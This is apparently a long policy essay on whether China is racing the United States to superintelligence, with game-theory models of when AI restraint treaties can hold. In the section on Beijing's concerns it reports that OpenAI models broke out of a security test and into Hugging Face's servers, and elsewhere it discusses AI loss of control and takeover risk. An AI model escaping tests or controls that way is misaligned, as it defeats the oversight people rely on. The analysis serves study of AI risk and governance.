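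Spending figures don't clearly show whether China is pursuing superintelligence. American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, according to Fudan University, but private investment is a poor measure of China's spending because the state does much of the investing there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI investment, which could fund a superintelligence project or factory robots. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which is a better clue to its aims because Liu calls pooling a necessary condition for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

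As of late May, Nvidia had not delivered any H200 chips to the approved companies. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own". Fudan University replies that this confuses cause and effect, because Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Both explanations are probably partly right. Domestic chips made up over 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and buying from Nvidia would slow their growth. But a government that expected the decisive moment within two or three years would have had a strong reason to accept the conditions, so Beijing's caution is more consistent with planning for a long competition.

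### What Chinese laboratories say and do

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu, a Beijing startup also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

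Some Chinese talk of AGI is advertising. Shanghai even has an "AGI Bar", which Qian cites in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* as a reason to ask what people mean by AGI before asking whether China is pursuing it. Many Chinese scientists mean something slower and more physical than their American counterparts do. They expect general intelligence to come from robots that act in the world and learn from the results, while the leading American laboratories expect it to come from AI that writes the code for better AI. The Chinese scientists' view suits a country that is short of chips and good at making robots, and Qian suspects that the belief and its convenience developed together.

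Chinese companies are also automating their programming. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Anthropic reported just over 80% in May, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The two companies may count differently, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Still, MiniMax was doing something very similar to what Anthropic describes as a step toward self-improving AI, though MiniMax hardly mentioned self-improvement.

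Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and a few say they want superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If so, they don't expect the winner of the race to rule the world either.

### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and it could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the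 passage on November 27 in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

But it is a short passage in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the lack of computing power in poor countries. Qing Yuan never proposes slowing down. The essay blames "individual countries" that impose export controls for destroying trust, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Some readers think the essay expresses the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and some think the Chinese phrase refers more loosely to a "burst" of intelligence.

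The worry predates November. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on the same website, compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. It blamed America's market-led approach and rejected any idea of giving up AI development. That month Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about.

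This is good evidence that people close to power in Beijing take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has a new reason to want an agreement but also a new reason to get to the explosion first, since a fast one would turn a small lead into a large one. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of an American race, believed in both the explosion and the danger. The Chinese essay expresses concern about the danger but shows no sign of ambition to win.

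### The case that Americans made the race up

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that the two countries compete, but he thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

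Liu's article, which draws on a paper that Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with two others, gives a history of American companies citing competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government, telling intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in an argument for looser copyright rules.

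These people had money at stake, but they could still be right, and not all of the story's promoters had something to sell. Liu traces the story partly to groups worried about catastrophic risk, whose main funder also funds *Transformer*, and allows that some promoters sincerely believe it. Whether it is false depends on the evidence from China, not on where it came from. As far as anyone can see from outside, Ó hÉigeartaigh looks right about the government. He looks less right about the companies than he did when he first made the argument in May 2025, before Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the goal.

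### Why intentions may not settle it

The original Manhattan Project did not appear in any public plan, and a Chinese version might not either. The absence of such a project from AI Plus is therefore only weak evidence that China doesn't have one.

Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose you start out 30% confident that Beijing has a secret program to reach superintelligence first. If it does, there is perhaps an 80% chance that its public plans would be silent about it, and if it doesn't, a 95% chance. After reading the plans and finding nothing, your confidence should be

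(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

Hiding hundreds of thousands of chips is harder. If outsiders had a 30% chance of missing such a program, finding no sign of pooled computing power would lower your confidence to about 12%. Evidence about chips and data centers is therefore far more informative than evidence about vocabulary, although a program that used few chips or took an unfamiliar form could escape notice. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, raises the possibility that outsiders would not recognize the results as intelligence.

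A government can also change its intentions faster than it can build data centers. A few Chinese leaders could decide next month to merge the country's best laboratories, and the engineers, models and power plants would already be in place. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. This could be a first sign that Beijing has begun to see them as strategic assets, or it could be a precaution against hackers.

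Washington should consider China's intentions in diplomacy, though many people conclude that it should watch only capabilities. Watching only capabilities is sensible for defense, because a Chinese model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whatever its makers intended. But a government that mainly wants better factories gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, while one racing to build it would have to abandon its goal. The two could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same American proposal, even if they had identical chips and models. American officials who assume the worst will never make the proposal, so they won't learn how China would respond.

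### How a false race story could become true

Suppose China has no plan to reach superintelligence first, but officials in Washington believe it does. They cut regulation, bring AI companies into military work and restrict China's access to chips. They also announce they are racing for global dominance.

Beijing sees these American actions but cannot see the fear behind them, so it sees the United States as a country that wants to dominate. As a result, people inside China who argue for caution lose influence, which has already happened to some extent. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the US Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

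China then protects itself by building its own chips, becoming more secretive and looking for ways to hurt the United States in return. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a snowball that is already rolling. Americans take the secrecy and the state-backed chip industry as proof that they were right. Each side now also distrusts the other's talk of safety. The head of an advocacy group funded by Meta has blamed Chinese propaganda for American opposition to data centers, while Fudan University's analysts tie Anthropic's call for a pause to its plans to sell shares.

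In the last step, Chinese leaders conclude that America will build superintelligence and use it against them, and that they should build it first. The claim that the two countries are in the same race then becomes true. This can happen without anyone lying, and with each side reacting reasonably to what it can see.

The early steps have decent evidence behind them, but the last one has very little. The United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. In the four years since, China has responded with domestic chips, efficient models and retaliation, but apparently not with a crash program for superintelligence. The process may stop short of a full race, or it may just be slow.

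Once such a race is under way, it is hard to tell whether it was self-fulfilling or existed all along, though the order of events would help. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so ordinary competition clearly came first. If Chinese archives one day revealed a superintelligence program from 2019, the race would have been real all along. If China decided to start one only after 2025, and the documents cited American plans for dominance, the race would look self-fulfilling.

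China's reaction when Washington eases pressure can offer evidence of its motives long before the archives open. If China was racing out of fear, it should relax somewhat, and if it had always meant to win, it should take whatever it gets and speed up. The H200 approvals were close to such a test, but China did neither. It kept building its own chips and was in no hurry to buy, perhaps because an offer with so many conditions did not seem like an easing of pressure. A cleaner test would be to make a concession with no conditions and see whether China began to pool its computing power.

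### Promises that cost no time

Race framing can weaken agreements even if the last step never comes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief called the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that each month gained matters more to national security than any risk oversight could reduce. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that in both the United States and China this belief holds back domestic regulation and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

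If a government values a month of progress more than any gain in safety, it will refuse every commitment that would delay it by a month. It will sign commitments that don't slow it down, such as a statement that AI should serve humanity. Negotiators who want a signature will therefore remove deadlines, inspections and limits until only the statement is left. Bessent's proposal in May fits this pattern fairly well, because the protocol he described was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would restrict terrorists and criminals more than either government.

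Abiri also thinks that the belief is wrong on its own terms, because leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But that gap is in test scores, and models two percent apart on a test could still differ greatly in what they can do. The argument is also less convincing as an explanation of why international pledges are so weak. Some would have been weak without a race, since governments sign empty declarations on plenty of subjects where nobody is racing. Qing Yuan, a critic of American policy, lists several other causes in AI, including slow negotiations, rival forums and disagreement between countries about what safety means.

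The Regulation Sacrifice is an objection to delay, so some agreements that go beyond a declaration would be compatible with it. A telephone line for AI accidents would not delay research, and a shared safety test that took an afternoon would delay it very little. A test that held up a release for three months would cause a delay about as long as the current American lead.

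## How belief in a decisive prize changes the incentive to agree

Whether a three-month delay matters depends mostly on what the other side does in that time. If Chinese laboratories would wait too, the United States would lose little by pausing. If they would use the time to overtake, a government that expects AI to decide everything will feel it can't pause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to work out how sure a government would need to be that the other side would wait too.

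### Prisoners, hunters and frightened states

Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both keep quiet. In the AI version of the dilemma, the United States should race if China races, to avoid losing, and if China holds back, to win. A treaty would be useless, because each side would break it even if certain that the other was keeping it.

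In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each government prefers joint restraint to winning the AI race alone, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who surround a stag together all eat well, while a hunter who runs off after a rabbit eats a little and lets the stag escape. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others will, but has reason to leave if he suspects a neighbor is about to. A treaty can work in a trust dilemma because each side wants to keep it as long as it believes the other will.

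The security dilemma explains how states that only want to be safe come to distrust each other. Jervis, quoted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and relations keep getting worse even though nobody wanted a fight. The problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. A data center that designs medicines looks much like one that designs weapons, and a model that finds flaws in software can help to fix them or to exploit them.

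Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about which game the two governments are playing. In 2024, Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thought that two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead might be permanent, and that "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage as an example of what it considers a nearly universal mistake. If Aschenbrenner is right, negotiators are wasting their time, but if the philosophy teacher is right, a government that races without first proposing an agreement may miss a deal that both sides would have kept.

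### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose that each government can either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60, since they keep the ordinary benefits of AI without the danger. Winning the race is worth 100, losing it −100, and a catastrophe −200 to both. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one side races and 30% if both do, because two racers hurry more than one. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each wins half the time. On average, then:

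- Racing alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 40.
- Holding back while the other races is worth 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−200) = −120.
- If both race, each gets 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100)) + 0.3 × (−200) = −60.

This is a trust dilemma, in which each government does better by matching the other's choice. Holding back yields 60 rather than 40 if the other government holds back, and racing yields −60 rather than −120 if it races.

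Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 60*p* − 120(1 − *p*), or 180*p* − 120. Racing is worth 40*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 60. The two are equal when 80*p* = 60, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 75%. A government that is 70% confident its rival will hold back should race, even though it would much prefer the deal.

The threshold is so high because one mistake leads to three times as large a loss as the other. A government loses 60 if it holds back while the other side races, and 20 if it races when the other side would have held back. Holding back therefore makes sense only if the odds are better than three to one that the other side will do the same.

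If the prize is less decisive, so that winning is worth 50 and losing −50, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 50 − 40 = 0 and holding back against a racer is worth 0.8 × (−50) − 40 = −80. If both race, each still gets −60. A side now gives up 60 by racing when the other holds back, but loses only 20 by holding back when the other races, so the threshold falls to 25%.

In the final case, the prize has its original value and every race carries only a 5% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, which beats the 60 from joint restraint. If both governments race, each gets −10, while a government that holds back as the other races gets −105. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get −10 when they could each have had 60.

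| What both governments believe | Racing alone | Holding back against a racer | Both racing | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize, 20–30% danger | 40 | −120 | −60 | 75% |
| Smaller prize, 20–30% danger | 0 | −80 | −60 | 25% |
| Decisive prize, 5% danger | 85 | −105 | −10 | No amount is enough |
| Smaller prize, 5% danger | 37.5 | −57.5 | −10 | 68% |

People who believe in a decisive prize need more trust before they will sign a deal, but they have a reason to want one if they also believe in a shared catastrophe. Someone who holds both beliefs is in the top row and sincerely wants an agreement but would find it very hard to sign one. Inspections could help that person because they raise *p*. They can't help someone in the third row, who would cheat even on a partner known to be honest. An American official who says that China can't be trusted might be in either row, and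 better monitoring would change the official's mind only if he or she is in the top one.

### How much danger is enough

The LessWrong post has a similar model with a simpler starting point, in which joint restraint is worth nothing to either side. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe passes

*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad the catastrophe is. If the two are the same size, the chance has to exceed 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is. The post is answering the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. On this model Ash is right only if winning is at least as good as doom is bad.

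A reader might well think that it is. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which few other prizes could offer.

The value of joint restraint also matters, which the post obscures by setting it to zero. With the first set of payoffs in the worked example, racing alone is worth 100 − 300*q*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe. That falls below 60, the value of joint restraint, once *q* passes about 13%. If joint restraint were worth nothing, *q* would have to pass 33%. So an agreement that stopped only the most dangerous projects and let hospitals and factories keep using AI would make sense to people much less worried about catastrophe than those who would accept a general freeze.

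The post is right that how bad it is to lose doesn't change which game the two sides are playing, but it greatly affects whether they can reach a deal. If losing is worth −1,000 and everything else in the first example stays the same, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the trust it requires rises from 75% to 96%, which is more than an American president seems likely to place in Beijing.

Abraham and colleagues put the same trade-off in terms of a gap. In their model the country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount *B*, because it can still adopt the technology. If either country speeds up by cutting back on safety, both pay a cost *c*. A country that keeps to a normal pace against a hurrying rival still gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

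(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma when the inequality runs the other way. Say that *x* is 0.2 and the gap between first and second place is 100. Speeding up then gains 30, so a shared cost of 20 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 40 gives a trust dilemma. Making AI more valuable to everyone changes nothing in this formula, because only the gap counts.

They also let the game run for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive and end it. If *a* is the chance that it arrives in a given year, two countries that each settle on one policy can sustain restraint when

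*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

is smaller than the yearly advantage of going slowly together over speeding up alone. With a gain of 30 and a cost of 20, the bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, going slowly has to be better by only about 1.1 a year. At 50% it has to be better by 10. A finish line that seems close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain even if the prize is the same size. Countries that react to each other can also use threats ("we stop when you do, and start when you do"), but a threat of future retaliation deters nobody who expects to have won by then.

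*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when Root adds accumulating shared risks, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals. The two RAND papers differ on whether repeated play helps cooperation, but both find that fear of a common disaster does.

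That fear does not guarantee a good outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", where countries race at an expected loss because they would lose more by coming second. The top row of the table shows this situation, since the payoff when both race is −60 and each government races to avoid −120. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That would be decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a pause only has to change what each side expects of the other, which is still hard but which diplomats know how to attempt.

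### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the case for racing refutes itself. They grant its two main premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it and that states are rational and know this. From these they derive three dangers that the racing country would have to survive in turn.

The first risk to the racing country is a preventive attack on its data centers, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope that the fighting stays limited. The country could avoid this only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or expected to win. But a rival that didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, so the country would have no need to beat it. Hiding a project of that size is probably impossible. And a rival that expects to win must be very close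 behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety work.

The winner could also lose control of its AI, since an AI that could overpower any army could overpower its owner's. It would probably have improved extremely fast to get so far ahead of every other country's AI, which makes losing control more likely. Even if the AI stays under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States might lose its own democracy while beating China.

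Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma in which both would vastly prefer restraint. They add that the countries need less trust as the gap between the good and bad outcomes widens, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

This last step is weaker than it looks. In Katzke and Futerman's own illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. Racing when the other side holds back loses 8, while holding back when the other side races loses only 1, so restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 1 ÷ 9, or 11%, likely to hold back. But these payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than both racing, and Katzke and Futerman say that a state would count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, like extinction. If losing is as bad as catastrophe in the worked example (−200),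 the required trust rises from 75% to 84%. Higher stakes alone don't lower the threshold, since multiplying every payoff in the table by ten leaves every threshold unchanged.

Their argument works only if a race is so dangerous that joining it offers almost no protection, which is possible. If the chance of catastrophe with two racers were 60% instead of 30%, both racing would be worth −120, the same as holding back alone, and a frightened government would gain nothing by racing. This is their main disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who thinks racing against a racer greatly improves a country's chances. They think war or loss of control would probably ruin it anyway.

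Another of their examples shows how a sensible state might race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It should stop only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build it.

### Rational, informed and visible

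Governments can rationally disagree about how bad defeat is compared with extinction. During the making of the atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that a test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that risk with all of humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

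Interests also differ within a state. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a drawback of winning, which it would be for the American public, but the handful of officials or executives who would hold that power might see it as one reason to want to win.

The assumption that governments are well informed is also questionable, because neither Washington nor Beijing consistently behaves as though the first superintelligence will decide everything. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction, because nobody has any experience of it. A government that dismisses it has little reason to race or to bomb data centers, but also little reason to give up anything for a treaty. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest if both governments fully believe in the prize and the danger, but they may come to believe in one before the other. A minister might be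 convinced by a single briefing that superintelligence would bring military dominance, but need years, or an accident, to accept that the winner could lose control of it.

Their argument also depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders can detect a superintelligence project, which would make a secret race hopeless and a treaty possible to verify. They expect such a project to need enormous data centers that satellites can spot, and to look different from civilian AI. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learn to train a system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips.

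Satellites can find the buildings, but estimates of what is inside are rough, as they are for Huawei's Horinger site. Satellite images also don't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a successor model. A superintelligence project would be harder to distinguish from ordinary business than once hoped, because the companies at the frontier in late 2026 sell their best public models to programmers and office workers. Inspections or monitoring devices on chips might fill in what satellites miss, but they would also be more intrusive.

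### How one side's choice changes the other's

In the worked example, Washington estimates the chance that Beijing will hold back and then decides, as if its own choice had no effect on that chance. But Beijing is watching what Washington does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this central to their case. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that would race no matter what, because they think no real opponent is like that.

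Suppose Beijing is certain to race if Washington does, so racing is worth −60 to Washington. If Washington visibly holds back, Beijing does the same with probability *r*. Restraint is then worth 180*r* − 120, which is better than −60 when *r* is above one third. The payoffs, including the decisive prize, are unchanged, but the confidence Washington needs that Beijing will hold back has fallen from 75% to 33%.

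Restraint works only if Beijing sees it and responds before the race is over, and if Washington notices any cheating by Beijing in time. Hunter Ash's best argument is that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view of people who fear AI, building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act. A country that discovers too late that its rival has built one can't build its own in reply. The 33% figure is closer to the truth if the decisive stretch of AI development takes years, because each side can then watch and adjust, and the 75% figure is closer if it takes weeks. Abraham and colleagues' result about a nearby finish line also depends on how much time there is to respond.

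Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, which turns it into a trust dilemma. In the original game, joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, both racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They cut the value of both racing to 1 because racing is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring a decisive advantage. They raise the value of joint restraint to 5 because cooperation reduces the dangers and brings benefits of its own.

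They warn that only the order of these numbers means anything, so their final table doesn't give a trust threshold. The order does show which claims the argument depends on. Making mutual racing worse leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since a lone racer still gets 4, against 3 for joint restraint. Raising joint restraint to 5 would have been enough on its own to end the dilemma. A skeptic should therefore ask why joint restraint is worth more than an unopposed victory. If it were worth 3.5, the conclusion would hold only for people who already doubt that the prize is decisive.

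(It is odd that they don't cut the value of racing alone when they discuss the dangers. A single careless racer can lose control of an AI too, and in the worked example this risk is precisely what rules out a prisoner's dilemma.)

Their reasons for thinking that racing adds danger are more convincing than the table. Much safety research produces warnings, such as tests that show when a model has become dangerous. These are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. A race that doubles the pace of progress also halves the time researchers have to use each generation of models to make the next one safe. Solving the technical problem of control would still leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, or a preventive war started by the losing side.

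Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slowing frontier development also slows safety work, because safety researchers learn most from the strongest models and those models can do safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may hold for technical work, but argue that legislatures and treaty negotiations do not speed up when the models get better.

### When the two sides see different dangers

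Every row in the table assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 30%, as in the first example, while Beijing puts it at 5%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will race too, because by its own estimate racing yields −60 and holding back yields −120. One optimistic government, which could as easily be Washington, is therefore enough to prevent an agreement.

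Disagreement of this kind is likely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If specialists are this divided, two rival governments with different advisers are unlikely to agree on one estimate. Rendall and colleagues also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone. If two governments each have a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

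A government may also accept that racing is dangerous in general but think that it can itself race safely. If Washington believes that its own companies would have only a 5% chance of losing control when racing alone, then racing alone is worth 85 to it, even if it thinks China's chance of disaster is far higher. Aschenbrenner's plan follows this reasoning. The United States would use part of a large lead for safety work and then lead an international safety regime from a position of strength.

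Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs several things to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime once it no longer needed one, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. That last objection is specific to one administration. Any president would face the risk of a Chinese attack, although they themselves doubt that either country would readily go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

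One proposal, which doesn't depend on trust, is that a country could share its AI safety research even if its rival gave nothing back. Each country has a reason to do this, because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that a country did not want a race.

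The worked example reveals an awkward side effect. If safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe to 5%, it would also turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would become more attractive. That could still be a good trade. Both governments would get −10 from the safer race. In the more dangerous world they get 60 if they reach a deal and −60 if they don't, which averages more than −10 only if they reach a deal at least 42% of the time. People who think that an agreement is unlikely should want safety research shared for that reason, and people who think one is close have some reason to worry that reassuring results will weaken it. (In reality, better safety would also prevent accidents that have nothing to do with a race, so the case for sharing is stronger than this sum suggests.)

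### Caring about the gap

The analysis so far has assumed that each government cares only about its own score, but governments also care about relative gains, meaning whether the other side gets more out of a deal. A state may therefore reject a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain even more.

How much this matters depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose a government adds to its own score a fraction *w* of its lead over the rival. Joint restraint is still worth 60, because nobody leads. In the first example, racing alone gives the racer 40 and its rival −120, a gap of 160. Racing alone is therefore worth 40 + 160*w*, which exceeds 60 once *w* is above one eighth, so a mild interest in staying ahead is enough to turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. With the smaller prize, racing alone gives the racer 0 and its rival −80, so it is worth 80*w*, which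 exceeds 60 only if *w* is above three quarters.

In ordinary trade a modest gap does little harm, because a country that falls behind can usually recover. A gap matters more when it might give the leader a military advantage. According to an essay in Lawfare, participants in the AI race think the winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and that second place "could mean annihilation" if war broke out. A government that expects this has to care about the gap, even if it has no wish to dominate anybody.

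Concern for relative gains also weakens the main argument for restraint. In a catastrophe both sides lose 200, so the gap between them stays at zero, just as it does under joint restraint. A government that cared only about the gap would be indifferent between the two. No government is that extreme, but the more weight a government puts on staying ahead, the less a shared disaster will deter it.

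The four kinds of agreement differ in how much they affect the gap. A hotline for reporting AI accidents or a joint promise not to help anyone make a pandemic virus would barely affect it. Exchanging test results might affect it more, since American models are more secret. A cap on training would affect it directly because it would bind the better-equipped country first. Washington would have to accept a smaller lead in exchange for safety that it shares equally with China.

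## Bargaining when one side is ahead

Two countries that are level can both stop without either losing its place, but in late 2026 the United States was ahead. It had a three-month lead in models, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. A treaty that froze both countries would preserve those gaps, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay second for as long as the treaty lasted. A treaty that set the same ceiling for both would let China catch up once the United States reached it, so Washington would be giving up what it was racing for.

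Normally, countries that disagree over whether a ratio should be nine to one or one to one can compromise on four to one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted unequal ceilings on missiles in SALT I in 1972. But under race framing such a compromise is worth little, because people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think a lead matters only if it is big enough to win with. If both governments think domination requires a ratio of six to one, then four to one is no better for Washington than parity, and six to one is as bad for Beijing as nine to one.

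The side that is ahead can also cheat more easily. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the two countries would stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. It finds that a deal between equals holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If the necessary lead is twelve months, a cheater that starts level has to gain all twelve before the other side notices and restarts, while one that starts three months ahead has to gain only nine.

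### A promise the leader cannot make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight, since war is destructive and both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to roughly what the war would have given them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now.

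A made-up example shows how this happens even when a fair deal is available. Two countries have 100 to divide each year for three years. If they go to war, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. The follower would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 to each side. Both would do better by splitting the 300 evenly, which would give them 150 each.

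Next year, however, the leader will have new weapons, and the follower's chance of winning will drop to 10%. Fighting will then be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to the follower, so the leader will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the leader hands over everything this year, the follower can count on only 100 + 10 = 110, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

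If the new weapons cut the follower's chance only to 40%, fighting next year would be worth 70, the follower could expect up to 170 from peace, and a deal would be possible. The problem is therefore worse when the two sides expect a bigger jump in power, and calling AI decisive means expecting an enormous one. Nuclear weapons make the follower less likely to start a war over this, but it would still have good reason to reject any treaty that relied on the leader's later good behavior.

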